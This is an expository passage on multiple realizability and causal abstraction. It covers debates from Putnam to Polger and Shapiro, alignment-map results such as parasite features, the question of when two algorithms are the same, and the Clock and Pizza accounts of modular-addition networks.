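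Shapiro and Thomas Polger set stricter conditions in 2012, which they developed in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems realize a kind differently only if

1. the higher-level science puts them in the same kind,
2. the lower-level science puts them in different kinds,
3. the features that distinguish them at the lower level are among those that produce the function they share, and
4. the lower-level difference is more than a difference in how each performs that function.

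They sum up the conditions by saying that the systems must be "differently the same". The two methods of focusing arguably meet all four, since moving a lens and reshaping it are different ways of getting a sharp image. The difference in pigments does not, because it explains why the eyes respond to different wavelengths and not why both respond to light. Whether octopus and human eyes are a case of multiple realization therefore depends on which function we ask about.

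According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are a genuine case of multiple realization, but accepted in 2016 that they are. These verdicts seem to conflict, but the 2012 discussion concerned light-sensitive chemicals, so they may be compatible if the 2016 one concerned how the eyes form images.

These conditions exclude some famous examples. In one experiment, researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ferrets. Shapiro and Polger reject this case because the difference in the brains matches a difference in vision. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, objects that the conditions would also exclude many cases in which an organism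 maintains a function after its parts change, and biologists want to understand such cases.

Other biological cases fit the conditions better. Aizawa (2013) describes "compensatory differences", where several properties jointly produce a result and a change in one offsets a change in another. The source population and target B in the cholesterol example differ in this way. Such cases avoid Shapiro's dilemma because they share the higher-level property despite differences in the relevant causes. Weiskopf (2020) uses the physiology of early vision in different species to argue that diverse mechanisms can converge on the same functional properties. He maintains that these mechanisms differ by the critics' own criteria, and that his argument doesn't depend on making the higher-level properties artificially coarse.

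### Narrower kinds and more detailed explanations

Another response to Putnam is to accept that humans and octopuses differ and narrow the identity claim. David Lewis illustrated this in 1969 with a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if one is about this week and the other about last week. In the same way, pain could be one brain state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later proposed "local reductions", in which an animal with structure S is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P.

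Temperature is a precedent for reducing a property that is realized in more than one way. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum with no molecules in it can also have a temperature. Philosophers of science still regard the reduction of temperature to physics as a textbook success.

The drawback of using narrower kinds is that generalisations about pain or hunger across species no longer describe a single physical kind. It is also unclear how narrow the kinds need to be. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that one mental state might have several realizations even within one person's brain at a single moment. If so, a kind specific to humans would still be too broad.

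Putnam and Fodor valued general kinds because they thought general explanations were better. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone, and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of the pedestrian's nerves and muscles would leave out this pattern, because other callers use different movements and have different neural histories.

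Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that science aims for depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. An account of the pedestrian's nerves might be too long for most purposes, but he thinks the extra detail would not make it an objectively worse explanation. In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross argues that Sober's causal framework leaves out important aspects of multiple realizability. After correcting for this, she finds that multiple realizability is connected to a type of causal complexity, common in biology, that does make reductive explanation difficult.

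Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that a function constrains its possible realizers more than Putnam supposed. Almost any material could realize pain if its function were only to make damage lead to avoidance, but far fewer could if its function also included how quickly it spreads, how it affects memory and how it interacts with hormones. A functionalist who wants a richer account of pain may therefore have to accept fewer realizers.

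Polger and Shapiro raise a related objection to the idea that minds must be multiply realizable because they compute. A mathematical description of a computer leaves out its materials, but the causal processes in a physical computer depend on what it is made of. Leaving something out of a description doesn't show that it could have been different. Physicists ignore many details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, and nobody concludes from this that its acceleration is multiply realized.

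### Does it matter what the realizers are like?

Many philosophers have inferred from multiple realizability that psychologists can ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that this inference confuses two kinds of autonomy. They agree that multiple realizability, given some plausible assumptions, supports ontological autonomy, the claim that mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds. But they argue that it doesn't imply methodological autonomy, the claim that researchers can and should study the mind without studying what realizes it.

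Their example is chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, coconuts in the sand or icons on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row look the same, since this suggests that they move the same way. Cognitive scientists are in the second position because they are still trying to work out the rules of the mind.

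McGrath and Russin use the distinction against both sides of the debate. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists had already proposed, so psychologists could ignore them. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can still be informative. If a language model handles grammar by building something like the sentence trees that linguists draw, researchers can examine which operations it uses and whether it needed any built-in knowledge of grammar. The answers might lead linguists to revise their theories.

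Bechtel and Mundale, as McGrath and Russin read them, make the same inference in reverse. They argue that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that since neuroscience is clearly relevant, mental states are not multiply realized. The history of brain mapping supports the claim that neuroscience is relevant, but the claim that multiple realization would make it irrelevant is false for the same reason that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails.

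Artificial networks also make it harder to argue that multiple realization disappears when brains are described more coarsely. Suppose a network does what the human prefrontal cortex does in planning and self-control. Someone could count both as the same "brain area" only by ignoring anatomy and defining the area entirely by its function. Many different physical systems could then realize that area, so multiple realization would reappear at the level below.

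McGrath and Russin consider it plausible that current models or their successors will realize a human mental capacity, but they don't claim to have shown that any existing network does. They think that showing this for a particular network would take a more detailed technical comparison and further philosophical work.

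## Can an experiment show that a system implements a higher-level description?

The kind of technical comparison McGrath and Russin call for requires looking inside the network. Researchers can write down an algorithm that people might use for a task, change something inside a network that performs the task, and check whether the network's answers change as the algorithm requires. This is much easier with neural networks than with brains, because researchers can record and overwrite every activation, the number an artificial neuron passes on.

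Causal abstraction turns this idea into an exact test, but whether a network passes depends heavily on how flexible a mapping researchers allow between its activations and the algorithm's variables.

### Intervening and translating in either order

Let L be a detailed causal model, such as a network, and H a coarser one, such as an algorithm. Causal abstraction uses two translations. The first, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In a definition that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017, the translations must satisfy

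τ(final state of L after intervention i) = final state of H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. A researcher can intervene on L and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on H, and should reach the same state either way. Two models can agree on every input and still fail this test, as bubble sort and selection sort do when someone overwrites a number halfway through.

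Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in 2019. Each variable in H has its own group of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap. The value of each H variable depends only on its group. The abstraction leaves out variables in L that belong to no group.

### Swapping an intermediate result

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which gives four items and asks whether the relation between the first two (same or different) matches the relation between the last two. Psychologists have used versions of it since the 1980s to test abstract thought in children and other animals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that chimpanzees and two-year-olds can do it with some help from explicit symbols. Experiments have shown that neural networks can generalise in the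 way the task requires, although some researchers had earlier thought they could not.

An obvious algorithm is to work out whether a = b and whether c = d, then check whether the two results agree. For the list (1, 1, 2, 3), "a = b" is true and "c = d" is false, so the answer is no. For (1, 2, 4, 4), "a = b" is false and "c = d" is true, so the answer is again no. Now suppose we run the algorithm on the first list, called the base, but replace the value of "a = b" with its value from the second list, called the source. Both equalities are now false, so the answer becomes yes.

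This is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. A network that implements the algorithm must also switch to yes when an experimenter swaps the matching activations. A small network adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard does so. Its first layer has four neurons. The first two add up to p, the distance between a and b, and the last two add up to q, the distance between c and d. The later layers compute

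output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q))

and an output of zero means yes.

| | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | max(0, c − d) | max(0, d − c) | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source (1, 2, 4, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with first two neurons from source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The first two neurons are the group for "a = b". They translate to "true" if their activations are equal, which happens only when both are zero, and to "false" otherwise. The match also holds for other lists, unless both pairs differ and one distance is more than 199 times the other. In that case the network wrongly answers no.

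### Learning the translation

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. They usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several pieces. Atticus Geiger and others therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns the translation from examples. To look for "a = b" in one layer of a network, the method repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations each time.
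2. Convert both sets of activations into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, the alignment map.
3. Take the coordinates reserved for "a = b" and replace their base values with the source values.
4. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
5. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that the network's output gets closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

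The researchers then test the finished map on new pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires.

In the original version, φ is a rotation, so it preserves distances and makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the activations. In a network trained on the equality task, Geiger and his co-workers found no groups of neurons that matched the variables, but they found a match after rotating a layer.

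The search checks only the network's final answers, and φ learns to produce the answers that the algorithm under test gives. A flexible enough map might therefore learn to carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1988 Putnam, who had turned against his own functional theory of the mind, argued that even a rock implements every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four minutes a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules had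 the program's structure.

These arguments allow almost any mapping from physical states to program states. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect counterfactuals. A program determines what would happen from states it never enters on a particular run, and a list of what the rock did doesn't include this. He also required each part of a program state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts to affect one another as the program specifies.

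Causal abstraction builds in similar requirements, since an intervention tests what would happen if a part were in a different state. This rules out the rock as Putnam described it, but it alone doesn't rule out a translation that itself performs the computation attributed to the system.

### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. They make five assumptions:

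1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
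5. The network performs the task correctly.

They argue that the first four are realistic. For the second, they prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, loses no information when its parameters are random, ignoring rounding by the computer. The fifth limits what the theorem means. The theorem implies that a large enough network trained to sort lists runs both bubble sort and selection sort, but not that it also plays chess.

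The proof constructs φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire input. This is possible because the inputs, and therefore the activations they produce, can be listed, while a coordinate can be any real number. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No single input produces this combination, so φ can convert it back into any unused activations. The proof uses activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm requires.

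In the equality example, the swapped coordinates identify both (1, 1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4, 4). That is enough to determine that the algorithm would answer yes, so φ converts the coordinates into activations that make the network answer yes. This works whether or not the network ever compares a with b.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so they also ran experiments.

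In the first, they trained small networks on the equality task until they were more than 99 per cent accurate. They then compared three kinds of map: one that used the neurons as they are, one that allowed rotations (and reflections), and one that was itself a reversible neural network. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With the neural-network map, it matched every layer almost perfectly. A researcher who tried only rotations might have concluded that the network finishes using the two equalities before the third layer. A neural-network map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random parameters.

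For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, about what guessing would give, with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists here too, so the learned map was probably not powerful enough to express it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million examples it never fitted more than 55 per cent.

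The second experiment used four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence begins with the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with the neural-network map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so false matches are possible even where the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

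By contrast, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the largest model's task performance during training, and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests that rotations detect something the model has learned. But in some cases rotations were more accurate than the model itself, so a rotation may also supply part of the answer.

### Why this makes "same mechanism" cheap

Two networks can naturally be said to share a mechanism at the algorithmic level if both implement the same algorithm. But if any reversible map is allowed, two networks that perform the same task and meet the assumptions both implement every algorithm for that task. Saying that they use the same steps then adds nothing to saying that they compute the same function, so Marr's algorithmic level is no longer distinct from the functional one.

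A further task in Sutter and colleagues shows this happening. The networks receive six items and have to compute

(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)

By the distributive law, this is equivalent to

c = d and (a = b or e = f)

The two formulas suggest different algorithms. The first computes two "and" results and combines them, while the second computes "c = d" and one "or" result. With rotations, the second algorithm fitted the trained networks better, especially in the later layers. With the neural-network map, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly.

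In work summarised by Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed a related problem in 2025: several algorithms can match the same network, and a single algorithm can match several different parts of it. Two matching algorithms don't conflict if one is a coarser version of the other. For example, a network that computes "a = b" and "c = d" separately also fits a coarser algorithm that mentions only "a = b". The two algorithms for the six-item task do conflict, because neither is a coarser version of the other.

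The simplest remedy would be to allow only rotations or other linear maps, whose new coordinates are weighted sums of the activations. The theorem's construction doesn't work for linear maps, but networks may not store information in a form these maps can recover. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, a code that no linear map can separate. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Researchers who allow only linear maps to avoid the false mechanisms they would find with unrestricted maps may therefore miss some real ones.

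### Linear maps can also produce false matches

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". A direction inside the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but sends no signal to any other neuron. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no effect on its verbs.

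A rotation can make the idle gender neuron look as if it affects the verb. Suppose each state is a pair of numbers, with the gender neuron first and the number direction second, and the verb is plural if the second number is positive. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so both take a singular verb. Now suppose we use the diagonal halfway between the two directions as a new coordinate and swap its value from "the woman" into "the man". Because the two states differ by 4 in the first number, the swap adds 2 to both numbers. The result is (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap turns "the woman" into (0, −3), which is still singular, and swaps between two men or two women change nothing.

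An algorithm that used singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women would produce exactly these results, so the model passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't run. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the diagonal coordinate a parasite feature because it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

They prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a feature if three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output, and each group must be compact enough that swaps within it don't change the output by accident. A rotation needs stronger conditions, because it can't stretch a small difference between the groups. In the example above, a rotation would fail if the gender neuron's values were −0.5 and 0.5, but a map that can stretch the difference could still succeed.

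Real models don't need an added neuron, since they already represent many features that a given task doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps that rotate a layer and then apply a linear map to only two of the new coordinates. They first tested the gender-to-number rule in the language model Pythia-1B. The maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number in many layers, more strongly than rotations alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, another language model, the best swap with these maps shifted the odds between singular and plural by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well, at roughly 12 and 13, possibly because plain rotations were already finding parasite features in that model.

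The second task is more worrying because, unlike the gender rule, it tests a mechanism that a researcher might propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99 per cent accuracy. People who add on paper carry a one when the units add up to more than 9. If the model does the same, replacing the carry in "27 and 64" with the carry from "18 and 11", which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked.

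Several checks indicated that this variable was a parasite:

- Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained similar maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy, although no sensible method of addition uses a carry worth 3 or 7.
- When they removed the two coordinates from the model, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1 per cent. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence and not proof that the model doesn't use them.
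- When they plotted the two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other diagonal controlled the answer. In a similar plot for real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

The model may still have a carry variable in some other form, perhaps a non-linear one.

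### Catching false matches

One safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ more from the training examples. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the original test sentences were new but used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the neural-network map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model, which showed that the earlier match had depended on the particular names in the training set. On the trained model, the neural-network map still worked perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well.

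Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every false match, though. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentence positive or negative. They tested it on nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, and the swaps still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. A parasite feature can generalise well because it combines two real features of the model. The model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that controls the label, but the topic normally has no influence on that direction.

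Another approach is to prefer simple maps without banning complex ones. During Pythia's training, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler, so the complexity of the simplest successful map seems to partly reflect what the model has learned. But researchers haven't agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. They had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, and never settled it.

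Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A system implements an algorithm if one of those translations turns the system into a model of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. They show why the definition needs such a class with a circuit for the equality task that computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The circuit also computes "a = b", but doesn't use the result anywhere else. We can define a new variable, "c = d", as true whenever "a = b" agrees with the final answer. In normal operation this variable always has the correct value, and a reversible translation turns the circuit into the two-equality algorithm.

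Whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends on which operations count as interventions. Overwriting the circuit's own "a = b" variable doesn't change the answer. To produce the effect that the algorithm requires, an experimenter has to replace the rule for the final answer with one that ignores a and b. We can say that the circuit implements the algorithm if we count replacing a rule as a way of setting a variable, but not if we allow only changes to activations.

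They think the choice should depend on what we want from computational explanations, in particular whether they help us predict behaviour and understand how it generalises. They also connect the choice to representation, adopting a view on which a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can sometimes be wrong. The idle gender neuron meets the first condition but not the second, so a rule that limited interventions to representations would exclude it. Applying this rule requires separate evidence about what the network uses, such as the effect of removing a part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their definition of a parasite feature requires two "causally independent" directions, a term they define only informally.

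Because a system can make mistakes, the algorithm that matches it most accurately may not be the best explanation. Suppose a network solves the equality task except for one pair of different shapes, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would match perfectly, but it would describe the network as following an odd rule correctly. The algorithm without the exception matches slightly less well, but it lets us say that the network made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler description may also lead to better predictions.

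A passing score is therefore evidence for a shared algorithm only if the researchers limited the maps in the same way for both systems and checked that each system uses the variables they found. They also need to start with a causal model of each system. For a neural network, the program that runs it provides this model. For a brain, researchers must choose which variables to measure, and nobody can yet overwrite a two-year-old's neural activity to test whether the child compares the first two shapes separately.

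## When do two systems run the same algorithm?

Researchers can use causal abstraction to check a network against a specified algorithm, though the check can produce false matches. To conclude that two systems run the same algorithm, they also need to know which differences between programs matter. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a formal definition that would group two programs together if they expressed one algorithm in different languages, and keep them apart if they only computed the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no such definition exists.

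### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Most textbooks instead divide the larger number by the smaller, replace the larger with the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller, even if that multiple is above the larger number. Starting from 38 and 14, all three give 2.

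| Version | Successive pairs of numbers |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | (38, 14), (24, 14), (10, 14), (10, 4), (6, 4), (2, 4), (2, 2) |
| Division | (38, 14), (14, 10), (10, 4), (4, 2) |
| Nearest multiple | (38, 14), (14, 4), (4, 2) |

Mathematicians use the name "Euclid's algorithm" for both the version that subtracts repeatedly and the version that divides. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can still use it. Whether the two count as the same algorithm can also depend on the machine. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can turn into the same program.

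Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms count as the same depends even more on purpose than on personal judgement. Suppose one program reads a long text that another program produces. The second program could produce the whole text first and store it, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Or it could produce each character again whenever the first program needs it, which takes little memory but much more time. These are different algorithms for someone whose device is short of memory, but someone with plenty of time and memory may see the choice as a detail. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's algorithm from whole numbers to polynomials cares only that each division leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

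Gurevich and Huggins similarly argued, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, that whether two programs are equivalent depends on the beholder. They were responding to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who had proved that two ways of splitting one intuitive algorithm into interacting processes are equivalent. They worked out in what sense Lamport's two versions are equivalent and in what sense they aren't.

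### Small changes that add up

Blass and colleagues argue that fixing one person and one purpose doesn't solve the problem. A definition of the kind Shore wanted has to be transitive: if A is the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, then A must be the same as C. They describe chains of programs in which each program seems to be the same algorithm as its neighbours, but the programs at the two ends seem to be different algorithms.

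One chain comes from how Blass sorts exam papers. He deals them into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion (putting each paper into its place among those already sorted), and then merges the stacks in pairs until one is left. The size of the starting stacks is a matter of convenience. But with stacks of one paper the method is mergesort, a standard algorithm that only merges, and with a single stack it is insertion sort, which never merges. For 32 papers, the largest number of comparisons each version could need is:

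| Papers in each starting stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at most | 129 | 129 | 137 | 173 | 271 | 496 |

The step from 271 to 496 is arguably not small, but another chain has finer steps. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and does the same with each part. Some versions use the median of a sample of three items as the pivot, and changing three to five hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if we keep enlarging the sample, it eventually includes the whole list, and a program that finds the median by sorting the sample will then have sorted the list before separating any items around the pivot.

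A precise definition must draw a line somewhere along such a chain, treat both ends as the same algorithm, or count nearly every change as a new algorithm. This is a serious problem for an all-purpose definition. It matters less for a specific question, such as how many comparisons a program needs for 32 papers, because that question has an answer at every point on the chain.

Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, is more optimistic about finding a suitable definition. He starts with "proto-algorithms", which are essentially flow charts of operations and tests, together with a specification of what each does to the data. He then defines three relations between them. The strictest requires the flow charts and operations to be identical apart from relabelling. The loosest requires step-by-step mimicry but ignores the tests. Middelburg argues that the right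 relation must lie between these two, and suggests one that requires step-by-step mimicry including the tests.

His relations are exact, but they apply only once someone has decided which operations are elementary. To find the greatest common divisor of 38 and 14, Euclid's version makes six subtractions and the textbook version makes four divisions. If subtraction and division each count as a single step, and the inputs mean the same in both programs, even the loosest relation does not hold between them. If we write each division as a series of subtractions, much of the difference disappears.

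### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have had the same disagreement about neural networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach n, as hours do on a clock. With n = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. These networks are small enough to examine in full, but several groups have reached different conclusions about whether they all use the same algorithm.

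The networks first turn each number into an embedding, a list of numbers that they learn during training. The embeddings often place the numbers on a circle, so that a has the position

(cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. A clock face has k = 1 and n = 12, so each hour is 30 degrees from the next.

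The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa × cos ωb − sin ωa × sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa × cos ωb + cos ωa × sin ωb

To add 9 and 5, it starts from the points (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), at 270 and 150 degrees. The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of 2.

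The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. For 9 and 5 the average is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have averages on the same line through the centre, either at 210 degrees or, like 1 + 1, at 30 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, again the position of 2. A network can approximately double the angle of an average (x, y) by using absolute values to compute a new point:

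(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2)

For 9 + 5 this is (0.18, 0.35), at about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2.

Both algorithms then give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest:

Clock score = cos ω(a + b − c)

Pizza score = |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos ω(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. For 10 + 4 this distance is zero, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock and their average is the centre. The Pizza algorithm therefore can't answer 10 + 4 from this circle, but the Clock algorithm can. Networks solve this problem by adding scores from several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

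### The evidence for two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each transformer has an attention step, which moves information between input positions, followed by layers of neurons that output zero when their input is negative. One network had ordinary attention, which it could adjust for each input, and the other had uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. Attention can do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires, and the neurons can easily compute the absolute values that the Pizza algorithm requires.

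Both networks learned the task, but they differed on several tests:

- In the Pizza algorithm, a and b matter only through their average, so a small change to either embedding affects a score in the same way. The similarity of the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with uniform attention and 33 per cent in the one with ordinary attention.
- The Pizza score for the right answer depends on a − b, and the Clock score doesn't. On a scale from 0 (the score depends only on this difference) to 1 (the difference is irrelevant), the uniform network was at 0.17 and the ordinary one at 0.85.
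- When Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except one circle, the uniform network got only 33 per cent of sums right, and failed completely for certain values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.
- With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the uniform network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

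Networks trained with mixtures of the two kinds of attention switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks near the boundary may have used different algorithms on different circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, so the two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned.

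This is good evidence that the networks differed internally, but the tests don't establish every step of the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues treat the extra factor in the scores as the defining feature of Pizza, not the exact calculation that produces it. Two networks could therefore both count as Pizza while doubling the angle in different ways.

### Corrections at the same grain

Later studies found mistakes in this picture without using a coarser description. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined networks with uniform attention, which were supposed to be clear cases of Pizza. But the Clock formula fitted the complete network's scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit).

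The reason is that many neurons also respond weakly to a circle with twice the frequency. This adds a term to the score:

−cos ω(a − b) × cos ω(a + b − c)

The new term helps most where Pizza is weakest. On the clock face, doubling the frequency sends both 10 and 4 to 240 degrees. Their average is also at 240 degrees, and the minus sign turns it round to 60, the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these doubled circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. Yip and colleagues found that the absolute-value part of the calculation still follows the Pizza formula closely, with an R² of 0.99. So these networks run something like Pizza, but with a correction that makes their final scores look like Clock's.

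They also describe how the network doubles the angle in finer detail than the recipe above. Each neuron acts like one of the narrow rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Adding up the neurons then approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c)

taken over a full turn of φ. In the network they studied most closely, the sum was within 3 to 5 per cent of the integral. They trained another 150 networks and found the same pattern in most of them.

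The other correction concerns the networks with ordinary attention. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that almost every neuron in the first layer receives an input close to

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. This is a wave in a plus a wave in b. It contains no product of the two, so neurons of this kind can't be receiving the sum of the angles from the attention step, as the Clock algorithm requires.

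*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) works out what shapes such neurons can produce. For each sum, it treats the inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency as the coordinates of a point. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the points depend only on the average of the two embeddings and fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the points keep the two positions separate and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Such neurons can't produce the circle that the Clock algorithm would.

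They then looked at the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the "Clock" network's first layer, and the points formed a disc almost identical to the one in the "Pizza" network.

To see whether this was typical, they trained many networks of four designs: the two kinds of transformer, a plain network that adds the embeddings, and one that places them side by side. The main text gives the sample size as 703 networks, but the appendix gives it as 703 per design. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which shows how close φ is to ψ. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

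| Designs compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Uniform and ordinary attention | 0.03 |
| Uniform attention and adding | 0.10 |
| Ordinary attention and adding | 0.12 |
| Uniform attention and side by side | 0.20 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.17 |

Every difference was statistically significant, including the one between the two kinds of attention. With 20,000 points drawn from each distribution, even very small differences would be significant, so the size of each difference is more informative. By this measure, the two transformers are close but not the same.

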